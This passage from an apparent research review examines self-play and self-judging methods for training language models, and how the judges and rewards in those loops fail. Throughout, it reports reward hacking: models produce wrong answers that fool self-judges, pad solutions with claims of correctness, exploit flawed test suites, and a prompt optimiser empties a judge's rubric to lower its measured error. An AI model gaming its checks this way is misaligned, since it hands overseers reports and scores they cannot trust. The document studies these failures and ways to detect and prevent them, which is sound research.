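| Self-play without the quality score | The GRPO model | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | The GRPO model | 43.1% |

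Self-play raised the model's win rate by about 7 points, nearly the same as training on prompts from Alpaca, an existing instruction dataset. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the first three trained models are statistically indistinguishable and the further gain to 43.1% is weak evidence of a real improvement. The most striking gain was on the Vicuna prompts, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but with only 80 prompts in that group, this amounts to 14 extra wins. Self-play made the model worse on Koala, which consists of ordinary chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues suspect this happened because the challenger's questions were too orderly in style.

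Self-play removes the need for prompts, but the result still depends on a separately trained reward model. The final runs used the Skywork reward model. With the OpenAssistant reward model, rewards rose during training but AlpacaEval scores did not.

Kuba and colleagues print three of the challenger's questions. After 500 steps, the question is how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it is a request for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Impossible requests reliably lower the solver's score. The solver's submarine design gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times. A preference model doesn't check facts, so training can reward an answer like this if it reads well.

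### Where the right answer comes from

Three other systems write questions whose final answers a program can compare, so they don't need a preference model. They differ in where the correct answer comes from.

In Absolute Zero, the reference answers come from running code. The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to produce an output. Zhao and colleagues make three kinds of task by hiding the program, the input or the output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. The interpreter also checks that each program has valid syntax, uses no unsafe operations and gives the same output every time. The reference answer to a prediction task can't be wrong, because it is whatever Python returned. The drawback is that every question is about a short program.

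*R-Zero* (2025) starts with two copies of one model and trains them in turn. While the solver stays frozen, the challenger learns to write mathematics questions. The solver answers each question several times, and $s$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The challenger's reward is

$$\min(s,\,1-s),$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. It peaks at $s=0.5$, when half the answers agree. The challenger then stays frozen, and the solver trains on the questions with its own majority answers as the labels.

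The labels get worse as the loop continues. VentureBeat reports that their accuracy, judged against a much stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, and quotes one of R-Zero's researchers as accepting that this is a basic problem for the approach. The decline follows from the challenger's reward, which favors questions on which half the solver's answers agree. The majority answer to such a question is easily wrong, so the labels become less reliable as the challenger gets better at its job. The challenger can also earn the reward with badly worded questions, since they split the solver's answers as hard ones do.

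In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question and an answer found in the passage. The same model then answers the question eight times without seeing the passage. Using documents deals with another weakness of closed self-play, that a question writer and a solver with the same knowledge can learn little from each other.

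The challenger's reward depends on the variance of the eight results, which is $p(1-p)$ for a pass rate of $p$. Under the paper's formula, the challenger earns 1.0 for a question that the model gets right four times out of eight, 0.82 for six times, 0.37 for seven, and about 0.04 for all eight or none. For an invalid question, it receives $-0.1$.

| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
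| Questions | Short programs with one part hidden | Mathematics problems | Problems built from a passage |
| Source of the correct answer | Python interpreter | Majority of the solver's answers | The passage |
| Highest reward for the question writer | Tasks the solver mostly fails | Half the answers agree | Half the answers are correct |
| Main weakness | Only covers code | Labels fall to 63% accuracy | No outside check that the question leads to the answer |

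An example from the SPICE paper shows the weakness in the last column. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the challenger at step 50 asks for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. At step 480, it invents a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asks how far away the star is. The answer is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which the passage gives. The passage doesn't include the calculation that leads to that number, so the link between the question and the answer depends on the model's own reasoning. That reasoning is correct here, but when it is wrong, the solver trains on a false label even though the answer comes from a real document.

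Liu and colleagues reran the other two methods themselves and averaged accuracy over eleven benchmarks.

| Base model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

The ranking is plausible, but the table may contain errors. For OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score equals the best competing score to the decimal on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. Chance would rarely produce so many exact matches, so somebody should repeat the comparison before relying on the smaller differences.

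Liu and colleagues credit the documents for SPICE's advantage. Without them, the 4B model's average fell from 43.9% to 40.7%. But the average also fell to 40.7%, from 44.9%, when the challenger kept the documents but received Absolute Zero's reward, which is one minus the solver's success rate. The challenger's reward therefore mattered at least as much as the documents. The type of document also influenced what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning, compared with 44.4% on mathematics and 37.0% on general reasoning with only general documents.

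### Which questions enter training

A self-play run depends on which of the model's questions enter the training data and what an answer has to match to earn a reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two choices separately in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and the task of predicting a program's output. The solver was rewarded either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreement, the share of 16 sampled answers that were the same. The question writer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either the interpreter's output or the question writer's own claimed answer. When the filter was on, a program entered the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice; otherwise, anything in the right format entered.

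Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a tiny language they invented, with 15 operators and a single whole number as the output. Before training, the model solved 14% of the Python tasks and about 53% of the tasks in the invented language.

| Filter | Question writer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
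| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claimed output | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, even a solver that never saw a true answer improved almost as much as one that did. With the filter off, every Python run collapsed, including the ones that rewarded only true answers. The question writer had started to produce programs whose output can change each time they are executed, for example because it depends on the order of items in a set, and a reward for matching such an output carries no information. The made-up language can't express such programs, and the runs in that language with true-answer rewards stayed near their starting level.

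Pu and colleagues found that an agreement reward favored ambiguous questions over clear ones once the solver had settled on a common reply. In the Python runs with this reward and no filter, agreement was close to 100% and accuracy close to zero within about 200 steps.

A filter that only partly fails can still cause trouble. In further runs with agreement rewards, Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test questions hardly moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was 65.1% when 20% of the failing programs were let through, and 0.4% when 40% were. Even at 40%, an average that included other kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.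 Comparing agreement with true answers during training would have given an early warning.

They also report that an unfiltered solver rewarded for agreement collapses faster when the question writer has access to true answers. Their explanation is that clean, well-formed programs make it easier for the solver to settle on one reply. The evidence is thin, because the difference on the Python task is in speed, and in the made-up language the run with true answers ended at 38%, well above the 18% of the run without them.

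Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering, rather than reward design, limits stability. Their runs support part of this, since filtering was clearly necessary on the Python task, where the same interpreter supplies both the filter and the true answers. The filter is therefore itself an outside check, applied at a different point in the loop. R-Zero has no equivalent, because no program can confirm that a question in English has exactly one answer.

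Whether a filter is enough is less certain. In the vote-reward experiments, Shafayat and colleagues' models collapsed even though the DAPO problems were real competition questions with definite answers. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps, on a narrow task, with a KL penalty ten times as strong. One of their results is also hard to reconcile with the rest. Letting 5% of failed programs through from the start did almost no harm, but doing so only after step 150 lowered accuracy at step 450 to 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict filter. Variation between runs may explain the difference.

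### Question writers repeat themselves

The filter was so strict that, late in the run, fewer than 1% of the model's proposals entered the training data. Pu and colleagues describe three phases: fast learning from new questions up to about step 160, slower gains from reusing old ones up to step 440, then no further progress. Loosening the filter didn't help, and they attribute the limit to the question writer producing too few new problems of suitable difficulty.

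*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this narrowing in R-Zero. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, R-Zero's average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 42.9% after five. The 8-billion-parameter model lost less, ending at 53.1% after a peak of 54.7%. Meanwhile, the share of new questions that were equivalent to an old one rose from 71% to 84%, as judged by GPT-4o, which compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds.

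R-Zero's repetition penalty didn't prevent this, and by its own measure the questions were becoming more varied. The penalty groups questions by the words they share. A problem about chickens and rabbits in a pen shares few words with one about cars and motorcycles in a car park, but both ask for two unknown counts from two totals. The penalty also compares questions only within the current batch, so the question writer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without being penalised.

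Part of the rise in repetition is expected, because each round adds old questions that a new one might match. But with Li and colleagues' method, measured the same way, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Their method translates each question into a short program that would solve it, stores a numerical summary of the program, and penalises new questions whose summaries are close to an earlier one. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training, where they make up 30% of the total.

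With these changes, the 4B model kept improving through all five rounds, reaching 52.6%. R-Diverse still uses the solver's majority answers as labels, so inaccurate labels alone can't explain why R-Zero declined. Removing the penalty based on past questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, more than removing any other part. Even at the end, more than half of the questions were still repeats.

Absolute Zero also loses variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, fell during training. The model kept more variety when writing questions than when answering them. Entropy also stayed higher when the model received updates only for its answers, probably because training both roles updates the shared parameters twice as strongly.

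Some groups are again using material from outside the loop to keep the questions varied. According to *SPADE*, PasoDoble, whose question writer draws on a knowledge base of pretraining text, kept improving after R-Zero levelled off. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* mixes human questions into R-Zero's loop and selects problems of medium difficulty from both the human and model-written questions. The human questions serve much the same purpose as the human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, but they limit what the model asks as well as how it writes.

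These results come almost entirely from mathematics and code. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that the narrowing should be worse in other domains, because models writing questions favour tidy, familiar tasks close to their pretraining data and neglect rarer, more demanding material such as subtle metaphors. Without a success rate to aim at, their questions may also swing between trivial and far too hard. The argument is plausible, but the paper presents it as an open research problem, not a measured result. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own method, which needs questions that a program could solve.

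## How a model's own judge is exploited

In the rubric-based loops, self-judges were useful from the start but hardly improved after that. They can also be exploited, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a right one.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 19, finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes some searching, but checking it takes one multiplication and one subtraction. So a model that often fails to find a solution may still recognise one.

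Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. Let $f$ be the model that writes answers, $g$ the model that judges them, and $J(f)$ the average accuracy of $f$. If $f_g$ is what remains of $f$'s answers after $g$ has filtered or reweighted them, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

A self-judge is the case $g=f$. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are right $0.32/(0.32+0.18)=64\%$ of the time, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however strict the judge was.

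Song and colleagues measured the gap on pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question and judging each answer once. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under almost any judging method, though they could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute. The gap also varied by task, as the table shows in percentage points for Qwen2 models on trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles.

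| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. Song and colleagues suspect that recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the broader claim that factual questions are no easier to check than to answer, citing its own experiments on flagship models.

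The gap also changes during training. When Song and colleagues kept the same judge but used a stronger writer, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When they repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on self-judged GSM8K answers, the gap was close to zero after two or three rounds at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

### Self-judged puzzles and integrals

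In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), also known as RLSR after its method, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown. A frozen copy of the model marked each answer correct or incorrect. This judge saw only the final expression, so the model being trained could not influence the verdict with arguments. A program also checked every answer, but its results did not affect the reward.

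Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge, from loosely worded to very explicit. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. Later, the model found wrong answers that the judge accepted under three of the four, and the reward no longer tracked real accuracy. With the most explicit prompt, the self-judged model improved by about 20% over the baseline, the same as a model that the program rewarded directly. However, they arrived at that prompt by revising it until the judge wrongly accepted few answers, and they needed the program to see which prompts were failing.

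The model also wrote 9,000 practice integrals, solved them and learned from its own verdicts. On the 20-problem qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, it scored 43%, which the paper puts at 8% above the base model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but a one-point lead means little on 20 problems. The more informative result is that a model already better at integrals than GPT-4o rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as its judge. This is what one would expect if judging an integral is easier than solving it.

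### When writer and judge make the same mistakes

A self-judge has the same training as the writer, so it may share the misconceptions that produced a wrong answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a proof-writing model. When asked to write a proof and assess it in a single response, the model tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found the flaws.

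In an older experiment, a model's scores for its own writing diverged from human scores even though its weights never changed and all the optimisation took place within the conversation. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rewrite 23 college application essays while another copy scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. After five rewrites, people with a background in the humanities scored the drafts by the same rubric, with three readers per essay. GPT-3.5's scores for its own drafts climbed well above the human scores, which fell at the last rewrite. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises without the quality it stands for. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one of the four criteria, grammar and punctuation.

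In Pan and colleagues' experiment, sharing the conversation contributed more to the inflated scores than sharing the weights did. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, and the inflation was no longer statistically significant when author and judge could see different amounts of the earlier conversation. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model, but they did not test this directly by pairing two different models. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so.

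### How selection magnifies a judge's errors

Even a judge that shares no mistakes with the writer will accept some wrong answers, and training makes those answers more common. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, 59% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that fools the judge. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 30% of the ordinary wrong ones, and 98% of the ones that fool it. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

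| Round | Right | Wrong in ordinary ways | Wrong but convincing | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 51% |
| 1 | 63% | 35% | 2% | 63% |
| 5 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 81% |
| 10 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 83% |
| 20 | 41% | 0% | 59% | 91% |
| 30 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 97% |

Accuracy more than doubles, then collapses, while the reward rises throughout. The judge doesn't change, but the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 31% at the start to nearly all by round 30, because the wrong answers it could reject have disappeared. Convincing wrong answers make up only 1% of the model's first answers, so testing the judge on those answers would barely reveal the problem. The collapse also depends on the judge accepting convincing wrong answers more often than right ones. If it accepted both equally often, filtering would leave the ratio of right answers to convincing wrong ones at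 40 to 1.

### Rewarding answers that the model calls correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same pattern in a real training run. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained it on the GSM8K word problems. After the model wrote a solution, the same model read the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes":

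$$r(x,y)=\log \pi(\text{Yes}\,|\,x,\,y,\,\text{question}).$$

A solution that the model rated 90% likely to be correct received a reward of −0.11, and one it rated 10% likely received −2.3. Each update compared six solutions to the same problem, as in GRPO. The judge used the writer's current weights, so every update to the writer also changed the judge.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking a run that used the true answers as the reward. The results were similar across six trials. Replacing the live judge with a frozen copy of the starting model made little difference. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, by contrast, the judge soon became lenient, but that training also rewarded the judge for particular grades. In this experiment, training rewarded only solutions, and the judge changed as a side effect.

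Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept climbing, but accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun writing formulaic solutions that included claims of correctness and needlessly repeated the final answer. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they read. In the Countdown experiments, the judge saw only the final expression, so the model could not sway it in this way.

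The Qwen model's accuracy also peaked and then fell with frozen judges from two other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so the decline does not require the model and judge to share weights. Accuracy also collapsed late in training in a run with four judges, although the reward rose more smoothly. The reward in that run was the average log-probability of "Yes" from the live model and three frozen models from other developers. This average is fairly strict because the logarithm heavily penalizes low probabilities. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 95% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is −1.19, which is worse than the −0.69 for four judges at 50%. A misleading solution therefore had to satisfy nearly all the judges, and training found solutions that did.

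Showing the judge some true answers did help. For a fixed share of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct number into the judge's prompt, where the writer could not see it. Accuracy stayed stable for the whole extended run when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

It is surprising that 1% is enough, and the paper explains it only by saying that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward suggests a more specific reason. Let $q$ be the share of problems where the judge sees the true answer, $\Delta$ the extra reward that a misleading solution earns over an honest one when the judge does not see it, and $L$ the reward it loses when the judge does. Misleading the judge stops paying when

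$$(1-q)\,\Delta<q\,L.$$

If a judge that sees the correct answer gives a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being correct and a right one 99%, $L$ is about 6.9. With $q=0.01$, the inequality then holds for any $\Delta$ below about 0.07, as it would if the judge accepted misleading solutions 98% of the time and honest correct ones at least 92% of the time. If it accepted honest correct solutions only 80% of the time, $\Delta$ would be 0.20, so $q=0.01$ would be too small but $q=0.1$ would be more than enough. The known answers work like random audits with large fines, so the writer has to treat every problem as one that might be audited.

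If this explanation is right, the remedy depends on details of the method. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of solutions, which would shrink the large penalties to about the size of ordinary rewards. Rentschler and Roberts skip this step. The audits would also do little once all six solutions in a group were misleading, because they would all earn the same low reward and the update would be close to zero. Nobody has tested either prediction.

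### How far this experiment carries

GSM8K is an easy benchmark by current standards. Part of the rise from 30% probably came from the model learning to format its answers, since Wang, Li and colleagues report a far higher score for a model of the same size before any self-training. Rentschler and Roberts counted an answer only if the model put it in the required box, which pretrained models often fail to do. Song and colleagues saw the same effect in two of their models, whose accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain after the first round of training because they had learned the answer format. The early gain therefore shows that the self-judge rewards about the same things as the answer key on easy problems, but it is weaker evidence that a self-judge can teach a model mathematics it doesn't know.

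The collapse is easier to generalise because it has occurred in several other settings. Three of the four judge prompts in the Countdown experiments failed in the same way; majority-vote rewards rose while accuracy collapsed; and in Language Self-Play the solver began answering most queries in Python to get higher scores from a reward model. But the long Meta-Evaluation runs all trained the same base model, so accuracy may start to fall at a very different point for other models.

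The evidence for the 1% remedy comes from one model on one benchmark, GSM8K. Every GSM8K problem has a whole-number answer, so a judge that can see the answer only has to compare two numbers. A judge shown one acceptable letter of condolence could not recognise a bad letter nearly as reliably.

Rentschler and Roberts also tested a judge outside mathematics, on questions about a supplied text. They combined a reward for matching the known answer with the judge's view of whether the text supported the model's answer. On a separate test in which the text contradicts common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4% with the combined reward and 61.8% with the known-answer reward alone. But on the kinds of question the model had trained on, adding the judge lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%, even though every question had a known answer. On one set, DROP, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Rentschler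 and Roberts recommend using self-judging to complement verifiable rewards, not to replace them.

### Predicting which errors training will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a developer who could tell which of them training would exploit could fix those first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from two numbers that they measure before training. One is $\hat p$, how often the starting model produces a given kind of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. The other is the judge's false-positive rate for that kind, meaning how often it accepts such an answer. Their product is the exposure:

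$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\mathrm{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their runs. A kind of answer that appears 2% of the time and passes the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears 0.5% of the time and passes 95% of the time earns about 1.2. The exposure formula predicts that training will exploit the more common one first, although the judge is more easily fooled by the other.

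Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of empty answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. For six further runs, they chose pairs of empty answers for which exposure and one of its two factors led to different predictions, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

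The two factors also explain why training exploited a fine-tuned judge more often than the original, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two common kinds of empty answer much more often. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether training will exploit it.

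Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO with standard scaling gives an accepted answer in a group of eight a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}},$$

where $a$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. On easy problems, with about 64% accepted, the weight is 0.7. On hard ones, with about 20% accepted, it is 1.9, because an answer that fools the judge is often one of the few to earn anything. Training therefore pushes hardest towards exploits on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

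Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another kind of answer, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first, much as the rare but convincing answers do in the calculation above. The method also requires a developer to know in advance which kinds of empty answer to look for. At this small scale, the model almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning before training began. Their judges could also see a reference answer and were not copies of the model in training. In the Meta-Evaluation runs, by contrast, the exploits emerged on their own over much longer training.

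In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on programming problems with a flawed test suite as the reward. A 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while its pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By regularly questioning the model about a fixed set of solutions, they found that it had learned to predict which solutions the flawed tests would accept before it began to exploit them often. When they switched to a correct reward, the exploits stopped, but the model kept this knowledge and quickly resumed exploiting the tests when the flawed ones came back. The checker here was a program rather than a model, so the result bears only indirectly on self-judges, but it suggests that a remedy such as the 1% of true answers may suppress an exploit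 without removing the model's knowledge of it.

### Agreement with people on a small sample

Developers often check a judge by how well it agrees with human graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that automatically rewrite prompts without changing any weights. One judge scored code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it gave the same score as the human graders 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 directories, it agreed with the reference scores 51.9% of the time.

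The drop is real, but the source of the scores changed along with the set of directories. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model that Wahi had calibrated to their scores scored the other 39. If the judge was tuned on those same 15 directories and still matched 12 of them, it matched 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Some of that gap is overfitting to the small sample, and some may be mistakes in the model's scores. Wahi acknowledges that this treats a model's scores as ground truth, which the paper argues against.

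Six rounds of revising this judge's instructions also helped little. Stricter definitions and rules for particular defects left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. The only gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five directories out of 54.

Automatic prompt-rewriting also exploited weaknesses in the program around the judge. In one early run, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scores, so the measured error fell and the program selected the empty rubric as the best version. Wahi's system now applies fixed mechanical checks that a model's approval cannot override. It also includes test cases that no honest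 answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. A proposal earned a reward of 1 when model judges with access to a published paper's abstract decided that it matched the paper's central idea. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, a single judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning that the experts also accepted 85% of the ideas it accepted. A panel in which two models argued over each idea and a third decided had a precision of 1.00.

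Discussion alone may not explain the contrast with the four judges that collapsed on GSM8K, because the panel had other advantages. It used a 120-billion-parameter model to judge a much smaller one, and it always had the true idea in view. The team also tried more than fifty judge prompts and measured its revisions on the same 177 examples, which risks the kind of overfitting that Wahi describes. A fixed set of examples also cannot include exploits that a model has yet to find. Salimi and colleagues found an exploit that would be hard to anticipate, in which the model left part of its proposal unfinished and the judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, then gave the model credit for it.

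### Checking the checker

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are hard for a model to judge, because there is no final number to compare and a single subtle gap makes a proof invalid. DeepSeekMath-V2 was designed to address this problem, and human experts take part at several stages.

1. The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 1 (complete).
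2. Reinforcement learning trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and give it a score. With $s$ the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$.
3. Mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and these scores trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the flaws in an analysis are real.
4. The verifier's reward then became the product of its score accuracy and the meta-verifier's opinion of its analysis.
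5. The finished verifier supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs.

In step 2, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the flaw it names. After step 3 closed this loophole, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while scoring accuracy stayed the same. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and its judgments were part of the reward, so the rise is weaker evidence than new expert grading would have been.

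The proof writer also has to assess its own work. Let $s$ now be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's score for itself, and $m$ the meta-verification score of the writer's self-assessment. When the output has the right format, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

Suppose the self-assessment is otherwise sound, with $m=1$. A writer that produces a worthless proof and admits it gets a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets 0. A good proof with an honest assessment gets 1. The writer therefore gains by admitting a flaw, but gains more by fixing it. This addresses the overconfidence that Shao and colleagues had seen when the model assessed its own proofs.

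As the proofs got better, their errors got harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every flaw it reports. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to human experts or are dropped. This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

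Repeated checking works well on flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If one analysis finds a flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses will all miss it in only about one of every 850 proofs that contain it. But repeated checking doesn't help if the verifier never notices the flaw. The procedure then labels the proof as correct, and the next round trains the verifier to accept it.

The meta-judge in the Meta-Rewarding experiments had no human labels for its comparisons and came to favour lenient grades. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from expert scores. The paper describes its task as easier than finding flaws from scratch, so a limited amount of expert time could train it. Each added layer of checking reduces the human work, but the top layer still needs an outside standard.

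Experts also graded the final contest proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing many proofs and checking each one 64 times. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved completely had passed all 64 checks, and on the problems it failed, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs.

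## How far the trained model ends up from the base model

Even a judge that cannot be fooled scores only the answers it is given. Self-training can therefore raise a model's scores on proofs or puzzles while the model loses an ability that no reward covers, or drops all but one of its ways of solving a problem. Researchers look for such losses by comparing the trained model with the base model, and the result depends heavily on what they measure.

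### What each measure misses

Suppose a base model solves a question by algebra 10% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and gives one particular wrong answer the other 80%. The table shows three models that training might produce from it, treating each of these three responses as a single text. KL divergence and entropy are in nats.

| Model | Algebra | Trial and error | Wrong answer | KL, trained model first | KL, base model first | Entropy |
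|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Solves it both ways | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 1.54 | 3.19 | 0.74 |
| Solves it by algebra only | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.22 | 3.74 | 0.06 |
| Certain of the wrong answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

As in the majority-vote examples, the model that has become certain of the wrong answer is the closest to the base model in either direction of KL divergence. Both this model and the one that always uses algebra have low entropy, so entropy can fall whether training succeeds or fails.

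Pass@k distinguishes the last two models. In 32 attempts, the base model almost always finds a correct answer, while the model that is certain of the wrong one does so only 28% of the time. But pass@k can't measure the loss of trial and error, because it counts any correct answer, however the model reached it.

The order of the two models in the KL formula matters more as the trained model approaches perfect accuracy, because putting the base model first penalises the trained model even for making fewer mistakes. If the model that uses both methods cuts the wrong answer's probability from 1% to 0.1%, its divergence rises only from 1.54 to 1.60 with the trained model first, but from 3.19 to 5.03 with the base model first.

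Another problem with large values of $k$ is that a model can reach the right answer by chance. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses include the right one 64% of the time. A base model can seem able to solve a problem when it has only guessed many times, and the only way to tell is to read the successful solutions.

These figures don't measure whether people can still follow the model's reasoning. One possible check is how improbable the trained model's text is under the base model, but averaging over tokens hides local damage. Ten nonsensical tokens at 10 nats each add only 0.1 nats per token to the average for a 1,000-token solution. A more direct test would be whether a reader who sees only the working can reach the answer from it. Most of the evidence on this from self-training loops consists of individual examples, such as STaR's arithmetic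 working, which became meaningless when Zelikman and colleagues sampled with more randomness.

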